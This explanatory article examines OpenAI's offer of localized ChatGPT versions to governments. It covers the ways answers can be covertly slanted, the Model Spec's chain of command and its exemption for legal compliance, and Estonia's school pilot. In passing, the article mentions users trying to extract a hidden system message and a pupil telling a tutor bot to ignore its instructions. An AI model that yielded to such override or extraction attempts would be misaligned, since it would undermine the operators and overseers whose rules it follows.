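# Localized ChatGPT under OpenAI for Countries: customization, local law and government influence on answers

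## What OpenAI offered governments

On 7 May 2025, the American company OpenAI began offering national governments localized versions of ChatGPT through its partnership programme, OpenAI for Countries. Each version is adapted to one country's language and culture, and sometimes to its institutions or law. OpenAI has since piloted one for students in Estonia and planned another with the Abu Dhabi company G42 for the government of the United Arab Emirates.

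Governments have ordinary reasons to want a localized ChatGPT. A chatbot is of limited use to someone filing a tax return in Athens if it writes clumsy Greek or explains American tax law. But a company that can adapt a chatbot to a country can in principle also adapt it to the wishes of that country's government. This raises the questions of whether a government can change what ChatGPT says and whether users would be able to tell.

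### The announcement of 7 May 2025

The programme grew out of Stargate, a project to build AI data centres in the United States, which OpenAI had announced that January with President Trump and two partner companies, Oracle and SoftBank. In *Introducing OpenAI for Countries*, OpenAI (2025) reported that many countries had asked for something similar, and it offered them a package:

- OpenAI would help build data centres inside the partner country. These would support "the sovereignty of a country's data" and make it easier to customize AI.
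- It would provide "customized ChatGPT to citizens", with better healthcare, education and public services as the aim.
- It would keep developing its security and safety controls, including the physical protection of data centres.
- OpenAI and local investors would put money into a national start-up fund.
- The partner country would invest in expanding Stargate itself, and so in American leadership in AI.

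OpenAI wanted ten projects with countries or regions in the first phase. According to Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI*, it would coordinate them with the US government, which controls exports of the technology and would therefore have a say in where it could go.

OpenAI described the chatbot itself in three sentences. It would be AI "of, by, and for the needs of each particular country", in the country's language and suited to its culture, and it would respect "future global standards". That description did not mention local law. Nine months later, OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) included "respecting local laws" as part of being locally relevant. The addition matters because a law, unlike an accent or a school syllabus, can forbid an answer outright.

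OpenAI presented the offer as a way to spread "democratic AI", which it defined as AI developed and used in ways that protect long-standing democratic principles. It gave three examples: people decide for themselves how to use and direct AI, companies compete in an open market, and governments cannot use the technology to "amass control". OpenAI contrasted this with authoritarian AI that would serve to consolidate power. The definition concerns what people do with the technology and does not require the partner country to be a democracy. OpenAI also called close partnership with the US government the best way to advance democratic AI. It uses sharper language in its principles for national-security partnerships, a separate line of work, where it writes that democratic institutions should decide how governments use AI, rather than "regimes unaccountable to their populations".

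The definition gives people the freedom to direct AI, but OpenAI is negotiating with their governments, a tension the announcement did not address. Axios came close to raising it when it called the extent of customization one of the big questions, and an important one for countries choosing between American and Chinese systems. That commercial competition gives OpenAI a reason to be accommodating. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told Axios that the deals would not follow a single template and that some places might want a model "for a specific purpose". He also said that OpenAI wanted to protect individual freedoms, but he did not say what limits it would set on customization.

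### Ways to localize a chatbot

OpenAI did not specify in May 2025 how it would customize ChatGPT. Developers have roughly five methods, which they can combine.

One is better **language data**. Language models learn a language from their training text, and most languages supply far less of it than English. Adding newspapers, court rulings or transcribed speech makes the model more fluent and better informed about local matters. LatamGPT, an open Latin American model that is not an OpenAI project, takes this approach. The OECD describes its work on regional datasets as a way to improve the representation of local languages, cultures and knowledge. New data can change the substance of answers, usually for the better, because a model trained on a country's pension rules will get them right more often. But if most of the text available in a language comes from state media, the model will probably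 learn their account of events along with the grammar. Users would have a much harder time noticing this slant than the improved fluency.

**Post-training** is further training of a finished model. Trainers write sample answers or grade the model's answers, and software then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. This costs far less than training a new model. If trainers consistently give high marks to answers that treat a disputed island as national territory, then after enough rounds the model will tend to treat the island that way, even in new wording and in reply to questions the trainers never thought of. Post-training can change the substance of answers more than anything else on this list. It also gives the user the least evidence of a change, because nothing in the conversation marks it and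 the model can't reliably report how it was trained.

A **system message** is text that OpenAI places before a conversation and that the model processes together with the user's question. OpenAI could use it to instruct the model to follow the national curriculum when explaining things to fifteen-year-olds, or to avoid discussing the royal family. It could add or remove either instruction in minutes. Users do not normally see the message. They can ask the model to repeat it, which sometimes works, but they cannot know whether the answer is complete. OpenAI evidently thinks system messages are powerful enough to need a rule. In explaining its approach to the Model Spec, its public document on how it intends its models to behave, OpenAI points to a commitment never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in products it runs itself, such as ChatGPT.

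With a **library of local documents**, the model stays the same, but software searches the library for passages relevant to each question and gives them to the model along with the question. Someone who asks how to renew a driving licence then gets the ministry's current procedure rather than whatever the model retained from training. The substance of the answer depends on who chooses the documents. If the only document about a protest is the police report, the answer will most likely follow it. If the product shows its sources, users can notice when every link leads to the same ministry, but they still can't tell which documents were left out.

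A **filter** is a separate program that checks questions before they reach the model, or answers before they reach the user. It could block any question that names a banned party and return a standard refusal. A simple filter cannot add claims to an answer, but it can change the substance by removing them, for example by cutting the fraud allegations from a history of an election. Users notice a refusal, but they are unlikely to notice a missing paragraph in an otherwise smooth answer unless the operator marks the gap.

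Each of these methods can change the substance of an answer, and what users notice depends largely on what the operator shows them. Users can check for differences without the operator's cooperation by putting the same question to the local version and the ordinary one. A single odd pair of answers proves little, because ChatGPT's wording varies between attempts and answers in two languages can differ for innocent reasons. A careful comparison takes many questions, many repetitions and access to both versions, which a pupil with a school account may not have.

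### Who controls a national deployment

A government can use these methods only if it has access to the model or can persuade OpenAI to apply them. OpenAI's main statement on access is a short security paper, which it linked from the announcement on 17 May 2025. In it, OpenAI promises continuous oversight of everyone with access to its information systems, intellectual property and models, and says "no individual or entity will gain such access without our direct approval". It lists safeguards such as hardware-backed security (protections built into the chips and machines) and measures against insiders and supply-chain attacks. It also promises to evaluate the risks before each deployment of a new model. It warns that some advanced models may pose risks "incompatible with certain deployment environments" under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for assessing severe dangers from its models.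 A partner might therefore not get the newest model.

These are controls against theft and dangerous misuse. OpenAI did not address in the paper what happens when a partner government asks for different answers, and it left open much of how control would be divided in practice.

Axios described a plan to partner with countries "to build and operate data centers", which leaves open who would operate the system. Marietje Schaake, who wrote *The Tech Coup*, argued in the Financial Times piece *The US government has most to gain from ‘OpenAI for countries’* that OpenAI would own every layer, from the data centres to the model to the user interface. That goes further than OpenAI, which said it would help partner countries build capacity but did not specify who would own the buildings. Her reading seems right for the model and the interface, since OpenAI reserves all approval of access to itself.

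OpenAI does not mention weights in the security paper. Its promise about access to "models" presumably covers them, and if so, a government could not retrain ChatGPT without asking OpenAI. The paper makes access conditional on approval but does not rule out granting it, so the safeguard would depend on OpenAI's willingness to refuse.

The paper is even less clear about monitoring. It describes oversight of people who can reach OpenAI's systems, but does not explain who watches how citizens use a national version or whether a ministry could read their conversations. Data centres inside the country may matter here, because data sovereignty generally means that a country's own law governs the data. A host government may therefore find it easier to demand records of conversations than to alter the model. This is an inference from the design, and the contracts could provide otherwise.

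OpenAI also restricts how customers use its services. In a text that Amnesty International published in June 2026, OpenAI (2026) stated that its restrictions, including one on mass domestic surveillance, apply to "users and deployments" of its services. To enforce such a rule against a government, OpenAI must know what the government is doing with the service. That depends on the monitoring arrangements, which the security paper omits.

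The arrangement is different for OpenAI's open-weight models, which anyone can download. OpenAI brought these models into OpenAI for Countries in *Open weights and AI for all* (August 2025). A government that runs one on its own machines can retrain it without OpenAI's help, and OpenAI would have no technical means to stop it from slanting the model's answers. A ministry could build its own chatbot on the retrained model, though it would not be ChatGPT.

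### What partners have received

Later agreements were rather different from the May 2025 package and from one another. Greece agreed to use ChatGPT Edu, the version for academic institutions, in secondary education, and its start-ups were to get credits and access to OpenAI's technology, according to Reuters' *Greece, OpenAI agree deal to boost innovation in schools, small businesses* (2025). Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information announced that OpenAI had committed more than S$300 million to the country, centred on an applied AI laboratory. *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Malta agreed in May 2026 to give its citizens free access to ChatGPT Plus, a paid tier of the ordinary product. Localized versions of ChatGPT have been rarer. In February 2026 OpenAI named one pilot under way, in Estonia, and said it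 was exploring others.

The most recent example is Chile, whose science minister, Ximena Lincolao, signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. CNN Chile's *Ministra Lincolao y CEO de OpenAI firman acuerdo para capacitar a funcionarios* lists three areas of work: testing AI in the science ministry's administrative processes, training public employees, and supporting start-ups with technology, advice and mentoring. A joint committee is to meet monthly at first to set priorities. Constantin notes that the agreement is non-binding and has the backing of a US Commerce Department programme that promotes American AI abroad.

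The fullest account of the memorandum is GDA's *Así es el acuerdo entre OpenAI y el MinCiencia que firmó Lincolao* (2026), a report from the Santiago newspaper El Mercurio, which obtained the three-page document. The parties will explore the use of ChatGPT Work, ChatGPT Edu, the coding tool Codex, advanced models, and products for cybersecurity and health. The memorandum contains no commitment to invest, to buy a minimum amount or to place infrastructure in Chile, and any purchase of services needs a separate agreement. The first stage is free, but public bodies will pay if they then develop specific projects, according to El Mostrador's *Ministra Lincolao acuerda con OpenAI capacitar funcionarios* (2026). El Mercurio counts ten other countries that have signed under the programme, including South Korea, the United Kingdom, Italy and Germany. Chile brings the total to eleven, but OpenAI's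 first target was ten projects built around infrastructure, which the Chilean agreement does not include.

The dispute that followed in Chile was mostly about data. Gael Yeomans, an opposition deputy, wanted to know whether OpenAI would get access to Chileans' data and for what purpose. Cooperativa's *Datos estatales* (2026) reported that the memorandum does not authorize access to state databases, but the researcher Claudia López warned on the same station that later contracts could concentrate citizens' information with one supplier. Lincolao maintained that the agreement involved no data sharing or purchase of services, and that any commercial relationship would go through a public tender. CNN Chile's *Chile quiere jugar en las grandes ligas de la innovación global* reports that the comptroller general, who audits the Chilean state, gave Lincolao's ministry ten days to supply information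 about the agreement.

None of these accounts describes a ChatGPT adapted to Chile. So far, OpenAI has promised the country training and advice, and Chile may also get access to products that OpenAI already sells elsewhere. The tools to be explored include ChatGPT Edu, within which OpenAI built its Estonian pilot, so a localized version could still follow. A Chilean ministry or university that wanted one would have to negotiate it in a later contract.

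## The rules that limit localization, and their exceptions

OpenAI has set out its limits on localization in the Model Spec, a statement on localization dated 6 February 2026, and the usage policies that bind every customer. These limits do not match exactly, and the differences considerably affect what a government can do.

### The chain of command

ChatGPT often receives conflicting instructions from different people. In the Model Spec of 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) ranks instructions by their source and calls the ranking the chain of command. From the top down:

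- Root rules come only from the Model Spec and the detailed policies it contains. No message can override them, not even one from OpenAI. Most are prohibitions, meant to prevent catastrophes, physical harm, lawbreaking and attempts to undermine the chain of command.
- System-level rules also come from OpenAI, either in the Spec or in a system message. OpenAI uses this level for rules that vary between products or between groups of users, such as age groups.
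- Developer instructions come from customers who build their own services on OpenAI's models.
- User instructions come from the person typing.
- Guidelines are OpenAI's weakest defaults. Context alone can displace them: a user who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly lifted the guideline against swearing.

Search results, quoted text and retrieved documents have no authority at all unless a valid instruction grants them some.

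For each request, the model should gather every instruction that might apply and discard any that conflict with the wording or intent of a higher-ranked one. Between two instructions of the same rank, the later one takes precedence. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer sets up the model as a maths tutor that gives hints but no solutions. When the pupil tells it to ignore its instructions and solve the problem, it should keep giving hints.

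OpenAI also assigns each of its own rules a level, which determines who can change it. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the objectivity principle, under which the model answers from an objective point of view, as a user-level default. A user or developer can override it only by explicit instruction, not through context. OpenAI reasons that an explicit instruction keeps the change "transparent and legible". That works when the user gives the instruction, but OpenAI acknowledges in the Spec that users may not know about a developer's instruction.

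Governments have no level of their own in this ranking, but they can influence answers in several ways. A government can become a developer by building a service on OpenAI's models. It can also buy ChatGPT for its staff or schools and manage the accounts. OpenAI does not rank such administrators separately, but it mentions them together with developers, so their instructions probably count as developer instructions. A government can also ask OpenAI to write a system message or retrain the model, or it can pass a law, which is the only one of these routes that puts OpenAI under an obligation. Ministry documents in a search library rank below all of these. An instruction in one of them to call an island national territory should have no effect, although the model may still use facts from the document.

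### The red-line principles

At the head of the Spec, OpenAI lists commitments that it calls red-line principles. They are largely promises about what the company will do or permit, rather than instructions to the model. For every deployment, OpenAI commits to the following:

- Its models should never facilitate severe harms, among them war crimes, weapons of mass destruction, terrorism, child abuse, persecution and mass surveillance.
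- Humanity should control how people use AI and how they shape its behaviour. OpenAI will not allow uses of its models for "targeted or scaled exclusion", for manipulation, for undermining human autonomy or for eroding participation in civic processes.
- OpenAI will safeguard individuals' privacy in their interactions with AI.

Further commitments cover only the products that OpenAI offers directly to consumers, such as the ordinary ChatGPT:

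- People should have easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information.
- They should be able to see the important rules behind the model's behaviour. OpenAI promises extra transparency when it adapts that behaviour significantly, for instance because of local law.
- Localization and other customization, "except as it relates to legal compliance", should never override any principle above guideline level.

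The objectivity principle ranks one level above the guidelines, so a localized consumer ChatGPT should stay objective unless a law requires otherwise.

Organizations have more freedom. OpenAI encourages developers and the administrators of organizational subscriptions to follow the consumer commitments, but says "we do not require it" because the commitments may not make sense in every case. That is reasonable for a bank, whose mortgage assistant does not need to be even-handed about rival banks. OpenAI adds that users can always turn to its consumer products for a transparent experience, and that developers who restrict their users too much will lose out in an open market. Neither reassurance fits a government well, because a pupil or a benefit claimant cannot switch to a competing ministry, and consumer ChatGPT may be unavailable in the country or subject to a law that the same government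 wrote.

### The statement of February 2026

In February OpenAI applied these principles to localization and made two of the consumer commitments more specific. It wrote that localization may affect language or tone but "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". It also promised that if ChatGPT leaves something out because of a legal requirement, it will say in each affected response what type of information was removed and why, without disclosing the content. ChatGPT will also identify any information added.

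It is hard to keep both promises at once. If a law makes ChatGPT drop one side's argument from an answer, the balance of facts has changed, whether or not a notice appears underneath. The Spec allows for this by explicitly exempting legal compliance. OpenAI left that exemption out of the February sentence on localization, which makes the limit look absolute when read alone. The exemption returns in the next item, as a promise about how OpenAI will handle omissions. The most natural reading of the texts together is that a law can change the substance of an answer and that OpenAI will mark the change.

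The notice is still a real improvement on the Spec's general promise of "further transparency", because a user who sees it learns of the gap in time to look elsewhere. How well it works will depend on the method of localization. It is easy to add a notice to a filter that removes a topic. But if post-training has only made the model less likely to bring the topic up, the software has no single removal to report.

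OpenAI said the February rules "apply everywhere our models are deployed". It did not repeat that organizations are exempt from the consumer commitments, even though the only pilot it named, in Estonia, is part of its education product for institutions.

### A constructed example: a border dispute

In a hypothetical case, countries A and B both claim a river valley. A administers it, and most other governments take no position. A's government wants ChatGPT to answer that the valley belongs to A. A user in A asks which country the valley belongs to.

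**Consumer ChatGPT, no relevant law.** ChatGPT should answer that A administers the valley and B claims it. It can do so in A's language and probably with A's name for the valley, although the choice of name usually has political meaning too. The government can ask for more, but OpenAI has ruled out localization that changes the substance of answers and system messages that deliberately compromise objectivity. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which covers an earlier version of the spec, also lists avoiding "steering users with an agenda" as a principle. Users who want A's case can still get it by asking, for example, for a speech defending A's claim.

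Actual answers may differ from this intended result. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. Training can lag behind new rules or accidentally teach unwanted behaviour, and it cannot cover every situation. Slanted training text in A's language could also lead ChatGPT to repeat the official line without anyone deciding that it should. In March 2026 OpenAI released Model Spec Evals, a set of test scenarios for measuring how far its models depart from the Spec.

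**Consumer ChatGPT, with a law.** Suppose A makes it an offence to describe the valley as disputed. The exemption for legal compliance then applies, and OpenAI may have ChatGPT leave out B's claim. The user should see a notice that information about territorial claims is missing because of A's law. An attentive user can guess from the notice that somebody else claims the valley, so A's government may want to forbid the notice too. OpenAI has not explained whether it would then break its promise to show the notice, break the law, or stop offering the product in A.

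A law can also require ChatGPT to state something, such as that the valley belongs to A. OpenAI's wording seems to allow this, but its promise to identify added information means that ChatGPT should label the statement.

**A ministry's own deployment.** A's foreign ministry puts a chatbot built on OpenAI's models on its website and instructs it to give the official position. The ministry needs no law to do this. Its instruction is explicit and it is the developer, so the instruction overrides the objectivity default, and the chatbot should answer that the valley belongs to A. The ministry may add a notice, but OpenAI does not require one. The rule against agendas does not seem to change the result, because the Spec forbids the model to pursue "its own agenda" but allows goals that follow from valid instructions. In a rather similar example in the Spec, a shop tells its assistant to steer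 customers towards the shop's products, and OpenAI treats an answer that does so as correct.

A root-level section could support the opposite result. In it, OpenAI writes that the model should not "avoid or censor topics" in ways that, repeated at scale, could shut some viewpoints out of public life. A chatbot that serves a whole school system and never mentions B's claim would come close to that. But the sentence is one of several default assumptions about users' intentions, and OpenAI lets the model refuse a request when the chain of command requires it. So a chatbot on a ministry's website is probably allowed to give the official position. The ministry would have a much weaker case if it told the chatbot to deny that B had ever made a claim and offered it to pupils as a neutral reference tool. OpenAI could then object under its red line on manipulation or its usage policies.

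### What the usage policies add

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, bind all customers, including those that have not adopted the consumer commitments. Customers may not use OpenAI's services to manipulate or deceive people, to interfere with their exercise of human rights or to interfere in elections at home or abroad. They may not score people on their social behaviour. They also need human review before they automate decisions that materially affect people's rights in areas such as education, migration and essential government services.

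For the ministry in the example, the relevant rule is the ban on deception. The ban on political campaigning would not apply, because OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines campaigning as messaging at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. A government's position on a border does not fit that definition unless the valley's status goes to a referendum.

Governments need OpenAI's review and approval for any national security, intelligence or law enforcement use, and they must respect the principles for such work that OpenAI published in July 2026. Those principles rule out using OpenAI's technology to retaliate against people "for the lawful exercise of rights". The word "lawful" could weaken this rule considerably, because if local law decides what is lawful, the rule protects a government's critics only where criticism is legal.

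Two newer rules particularly affect national versions. A business needs prior approval to give third parties direct access to OpenAI's models, and this rule would probably cover a state-backed company supplying several ministries. Customers also may not use the models' output to train a substitute unless their agreement permits it. Without that permission, a government that disliked ChatGPT's answer about the valley could not use its other answers to train a national chatbot.

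OpenAI may also grant "specific partners" case-by-case exceptions to some of its restrictions. It considers the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments, and each exception covers only the approved use and conditions. OpenAI does not list every restriction that can have exceptions, and it does not promise to publish the exceptions it grants, so citizens who read the public policies can't be sure that the same terms apply to their own ministry.

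### The rewrite of October 2026 and the question of whose law applies

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganized the Spec around five values. The foundation is faithfulness to what people intend, and the others are minimizing harm, being honest and transparent, supporting human agency and acting with care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company's models now take more consequential actions and need good judgment where their instructions give no direct answer.

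The update seems to have kept the basic structure of the rules. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most rules remain defaults that users and developers can change. The model should still approach questions objectively unless someone asks it to take a side. If so, the results for the valley still hold. A new default on following relevant social norms, mentioned in *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026), could complicate them. In A, calling the valley disputed may violate social norms even where no law forbids it, and a model that gave those norms much weight might avoid the subject.

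Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts. He found the chain of command fundamentally the same and the red-line principles unchanged, which would mean that the exemption for legal compliance is still there. But he noticed that when OpenAI explains what root rules are for, it now puts less emphasis on preventing physical harm and protecting the chain of command, and more on not exposing private information or "violating applicable laws". Mowshowitz thinks this change is bad, though he adds that most key elements are present in both versions. OpenAI had already named lawbreaking in the October 2025 description, so only the emphasis has changed.

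The emphasis matters because root rules outrank everything else. If "applicable laws" include A's ban on calling the valley disputed, no user or developer could instruct the model to ignore the ban. If OpenAI means laws against things like fraud, the change hardly affects political information. The phrase also appeared in an early version of the Spec, in a rule headed "Comply With Applicable Laws", under which the model should not promote, facilitate or engage in illegal activity. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, Mowshowitz doubted that American law required that much.

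OpenAI does not name a jurisdiction in the red-line principles, and in February it referred only to "local laws" and "legal requirements". The relevant law could be that of the user's country, the country where the data centre is, or the United States, where OpenAI is based. If A and B have opposite laws about the valley, a student from B who asks about it while visiting A may be subject to both. It is unclear what counts as a legal requirement. A statute presumably does, but a regulator's letter might not, nor might a vague ban on insulting the nation that ministers interpret as they please.

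Root rules come only from OpenAI's own Spec and policies, so in practice a foreign law shapes them only after OpenAI decides that the law applies. A government that disagrees can then go to court or block the service.

The wording of the red lines gives some guidance on conflicts between law and human rights. OpenAI describes human rights as "paramount" to its mission. It attached the exemption for legal compliance to the consumer commitment on localization, but not to any of the principles that cover every deployment. On this reading, a law can deprive users of an objective answer but can't oblige OpenAI to help with persecution or mass surveillance. A ban on discussing the valley is harder to classify. It restricts people's right to receive information, yet few would call it persecution, and OpenAI would have to judge whether it amounts to "scaled exclusion" or erodes civic participation.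 Under the Spec, the model should also "default to inaction" when two root-level principles conflict. That is sensible when a user asks for help with a weapon, but when a user asks for information, inaction means withholding it, as a censorship law requires.

OpenAI's national security principles give the best indication of how it might weigh such a case. OpenAI concedes that some important American allies and partners may not fit a "democracy-based framework". For these countries, strategic alignment may count but should not decide the case alone, and OpenAI will also consider human rights, individual rights, oversight and the risks of the particular deployment. *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) applies these principles to national security and law enforcement work, so a chatbot for schools or a tax office would fall outside them. OpenAI expects its decisions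 to form a kind of case law, but it promises to share those precedents only within the company.

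## Estonia: ChatGPT adapted for schools

Upper secondary students in Estonia use a version of ChatGPT that responds to homework requests with questions. OpenAI and Estonian researchers adapted it for AI Leap (TI-Hüpe in Estonian), a national programme to bring AI into schools. This version is the only localization pilot that OpenAI named in February 2026.

The app is based on ChatGPT Edu, which OpenAI designed for higher education, according to *ChatGPT Education*, the University of Tartu's guide to its own licences. A version for teenagers therefore needed changes beyond translation.

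### A national programme with several suppliers

AI Leap is older than OpenAI for Countries. Eurydice's *Estonia* (2025), an EU policy notice from March of that year, already described a pilot phase planned to start on 1 September 2025 with 20,000 students and 3,000 teachers. The Estonian Ministry of Education and Research's *Estonia Announces A Groundbreaking National Initiative* mentioned negotiations with OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic. So Estonia set up its own programme and then looked for suppliers. Its teachers now have premium accounts for Google's Gemini as well as ChatGPT, which gives the country some bargaining power.

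President Alar Karis initiated the programme, and the AI Leap Foundation runs it under its chief executive, Ivo Visak, a former school principal. The ministry and an AI council are in charge of policy and infrastructure, while universities handle programme development, impact studies and ethics (TI-Hüpe, 2026). Principals are responsible for implementing the programme in their own schools (Euronews, 2026).

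The fullest public account of the pilot is an AI-assisted case study on Apolitical, a network for public servants. It puts the pilot year's budget at €4 million, half from the ministry and half from private partners, including the telecoms company Telia. It does not specify how much of this goes to OpenAI.

Teachers began getting their accounts in August 2025, but students had to wait until late January 2026. Estonian schools had no legal basis for using AI applications in formal teaching, which was an obstacle because of the rules protecting minors' data. Parliament removed this obstacle with an amendment in December 2025.

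The pilot covered all 154 upper secondary schools, where about 20,000 students in grades 10 and 11 and about 4,900 teachers were eligible. By March 2026, 7,700 students had activated accounts, and just under half of them used the app each week, fewer than a fifth of all eligible students. In May, OpenAI wrote in *The next phase of OpenAI's Education for Countries* (2026) that ChatGPT Edu "now reaches over 20,000 students". Unless the number of activated accounts nearly tripled in two months, that figure measures access rather than use.

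### What was changed, and by whom

**Teaching style** is the best-documented change. When a student asks for an essay about Greek gods, the Estonian app first asks what the essay is for and whether the student is short of time, then tries to lead the student towards writing it, whereas ordinary ChatGPT writes the essay. ChatGPT has an optional study mode that works similarly, but the Estonian app does this by default.

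ChatGPT was adapted partly out of worry that pupils would come to depend on it. The Innovator's *Focus On AI* cites experiments in Turkey and the Netherlands in which some pupils relied so heavily on a chatbot that, once it was taken away, they did worse than classmates who had never had one. University of Tartu researchers worked with OpenAI on the tutoring behaviour. Estonian educational psychologists drew up 19 criteria for it, such as whether the app helps students plan, asks for the reasoning behind an answer and prompts them to catch their own mistakes. The team continuously tests the app against these criteria and adjusts it when it falls short.

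The second change is to language. Outside language lessons, the app answers only in Estonian, and its replies are deliberately brief. The Estonian Language Institute contributes a language corpus and datasets for comparing models. In GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools*, Visak says the institute helps refine the models' performance and cultural accuracy, which matters for a language with about a million speakers. It is unclear whether OpenAI has trained a model on the corpus or the partners use it only for testing, and who decided on Estonian-only replies. That rule fits the state's policy of moving all schooling into Estonian, and a student who speaks Russian at home will notice it more than any other setting.

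OpenAI has said that the pilot incorporates **local curricula**, but neither it nor the foundation seems to have specified which textbooks or syllabuses the app draws on. An ethics review commissioned by the foundation lists the risk that the app may not be grounded well enough in the Estonian curriculum and Estonian-language learning resources. The adaptation to the curriculum may therefore be fairly limited so far.

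The app can recognise warning signs in a conversation and direct the student to Estonian support services. Visak wants all advice for under-18s to have clear local versions, with the emergency number 112 instead of 911, and said the foundation is "pushing our partners" to work on this. That suggests OpenAI controls at least part of these settings. The pilot restricted access by school year, and no account mentions a separate minimum age. The foundation chose upper secondary schools because their curriculum is flexible enough for quick experiments. Vocational schools were next in line for the 2026/27 school year, according to *Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi* (2026) in the Estonian teachers' newspaper Õpetajate Leht.

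OpenAI seems to have made most of these changes with written instructions rather than by retraining the model. Its education newsletter, *The Future Starts in This Room*, describes the Estonian version as the world's only high-school deployment of an educational ChatGPT "with prompts customized" to local teaching and culture. GovInsider reports that the foundation's own research and development team refines the app's "system instructions" in response to feedback.

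The foundation, which gets half its money from the state and works under policy set by the ministry, can help rewrite the instructions for a national version of ChatGPT. These instructions would probably count as developer instructions in OpenAI's ranking. The foundation has used this power to make the app a better tutor, but an instruction about a political topic could be added the same way. Students can easily tell that they aren't using ordinary ChatGPT, but they can't check exactly how it differs because neither OpenAI nor the foundation appears to have published the instructions.

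### Who can read the conversations

Visak observed that students often use the app like a diary and mix schoolwork with personal matters. A state that could read these conversations would learn a great deal about its teenagers.

Under the terms, OpenAI can't train its models on students' conversations, and the data has to stay in Europe. Visak told GovInsider that a recent law treats a student's exchanges with AI as private correspondence. Teachers can't read them without the student's explicit consent, even when a student has written something worrying. He also said that the data protection agency monitors the project closely.

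Estonia's Data Protection Inspectorate (AKI) has published general guidance for schools rather than a ruling on AI Leap. According to AKI's *Rakenduste kasutamine haridusasutuste töös* (2026), a school needs a legal basis and a specific purpose before it processes personal data, and should normally sign a processing agreement with any provider that handles data on its behalf. It should also make sure students, staff and, where necessary, parents understand which apps it uses and why.

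This puts a heavy burden on individual schools. The ethics review warns that they may have limited means and control to meet their legal obligations or to protect the rights of students and teachers. The main study of the app will also use students' chat logs. Visak acknowledged a "bigger philosophical debate" about whether that is ethical and said the government was moving carefully.

### Results so far

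There is no evidence yet on whether the app helps students learn. So far there are only a handful of surveys and conversations, and they don't agree very well.

About 900 students tried the app, called ITI, between October and December 2025, before the national release. Apolitical calls their reaction encouraging, reporting that they liked getting questions instead of finished answers and valued the promise not to train on their conversations. Later ratings were much less favorable. Park's *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026), a Korean review of an OpenAI report on education, checks that report against the foundation's first-year report. The app scored 3.07 out of 5 for satisfaction among 182 respondents. Its net promoter score, the share of people who would warmly recommend it minus the share who would not, was −27.5.

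A sample of 182 is small, and it is unclear how well it represents the users without knowing how the foundation recruited it. A low score would not prove that the app teaches badly, because a tutor that makes students do their own work may well be less popular than a chatbot that does it for them. But popularity still matters, because the programme was meant to offer an alternative to ordinary ChatGPT, and students who dislike the app can go back to it.

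Interviews suggest that some schools have more basic problems. A participant in AI Leap's student programme, who initially distrusted AI, interviewed 22 students and 11 teachers at five schools between February and April 2026. In Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru* (2026), the participant describes a wide gap between schools and says people at some did not even know how to create an account. That spring, the foundation and two youth organizations also held discussions with 950 students in 18 schools. Õpetajate Leht's *Noored tahavad tehisaru kasutamiseks selgeid kokkuleppeid* (2026) reports that students most often said AI cannot replace teachers and classmates.

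Teachers have adopted AI more readily. In the first-year survey, 794 of 828 respondents had used it in their work, and the 723 who estimated how much time it saved them reported an average of 1.8 hours a week. These estimates cover AI tools in general rather than the student app.

The University of Tartu is running a randomised controlled trial with Stanford University and OpenAI to find out how and under what conditions the app affects learning. The researchers will combine chat logs with standardised tests and track changes in motivation, persistence, learning strategies and self-regulation. Apolitical expected findings before the end of 2026, but Park found no measured learning outcomes in the material published by 11 November.

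The trial's comparison group and independence will both matter when the results come out. Estonia gave every upper secondary school access from the start, so the researchers can't simply compare schools with and without the app. They could still vary the version of the app or the guidance students receive, but Apolitical does not describe what they chose. Independence is a question because OpenAI supplies the product and takes part in the study, and the university helped design the app. In its November report, OpenAI itself advises governments to commission independent evaluations that a supplier cannot veto, and warns that activations, usage and satisfaction are not evidence of learning. It has promised to share the Estonian findings publicly.

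### Contested history and foreign values

Nobody has reported that the Estonian government asked OpenAI to suppress a topic or viewpoint. Estonia is reassuring in that respect, because the known changes concern teaching even though the state shaped the chatbot's behaviour in considerable detail. But a curriculum also selects facts, since it determines which events students study, what those events are called and which interpretations students need for the exam.

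A student might ask the app how Estonia became part of the Soviet Union in 1940. Estonian schools teach that the Soviet Union occupied and annexed the country, while Russian officials have long presented the incorporation as lawful. This is a fairly easy case, because the historical evidence supports the Estonian account, and the app could answer objectively by saying so and mentioning Russia's position. It is harder to decide how a tutor should discuss Estonians who fought in German uniform, or the government's 2007 decision to move a Soviet war memorial out of central Tallinn, which led to riots and divided Estonian and Russian speakers. There, an app could get every fact right and still steer students through the questions it asks. For example, asking why the monument offended many Estonians would lead to a different essay than asking why people disagreed about it.

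Neither OpenAI nor the foundation appears to have explained how the app handles these subjects. The known examples from the 19 criteria all concern tutoring, so the regular tests would probably detect an answer that gives away too much of the solution but not one that omits a side of an issue. OpenAI's consumer commitments on objectivity and omission notices don't apply because the app is an organizational deployment. Students who also have ordinary ChatGPT can compare its answers with the app's.

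Estonia's own experts have worried more about the foreign provider's influence on answers than the government's. The foundation commissioned the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics to examine the programme between January and June 2026, under the philosopher Margit Sutrop and the AI ethics specialist Katrin Laas-Mikko. TI-Hüpe's *AI Leap Risk Assessment* lists 12 risks, including "value drift", the possibility that an app controlled by a foreign provider will convey values that conflict with those of the Estonian state. From this point of view, government influence over the answers is partly a remedy because it lets an elected government correct an American company's assumptions, though it also requires trust in whoever defines the state's values.

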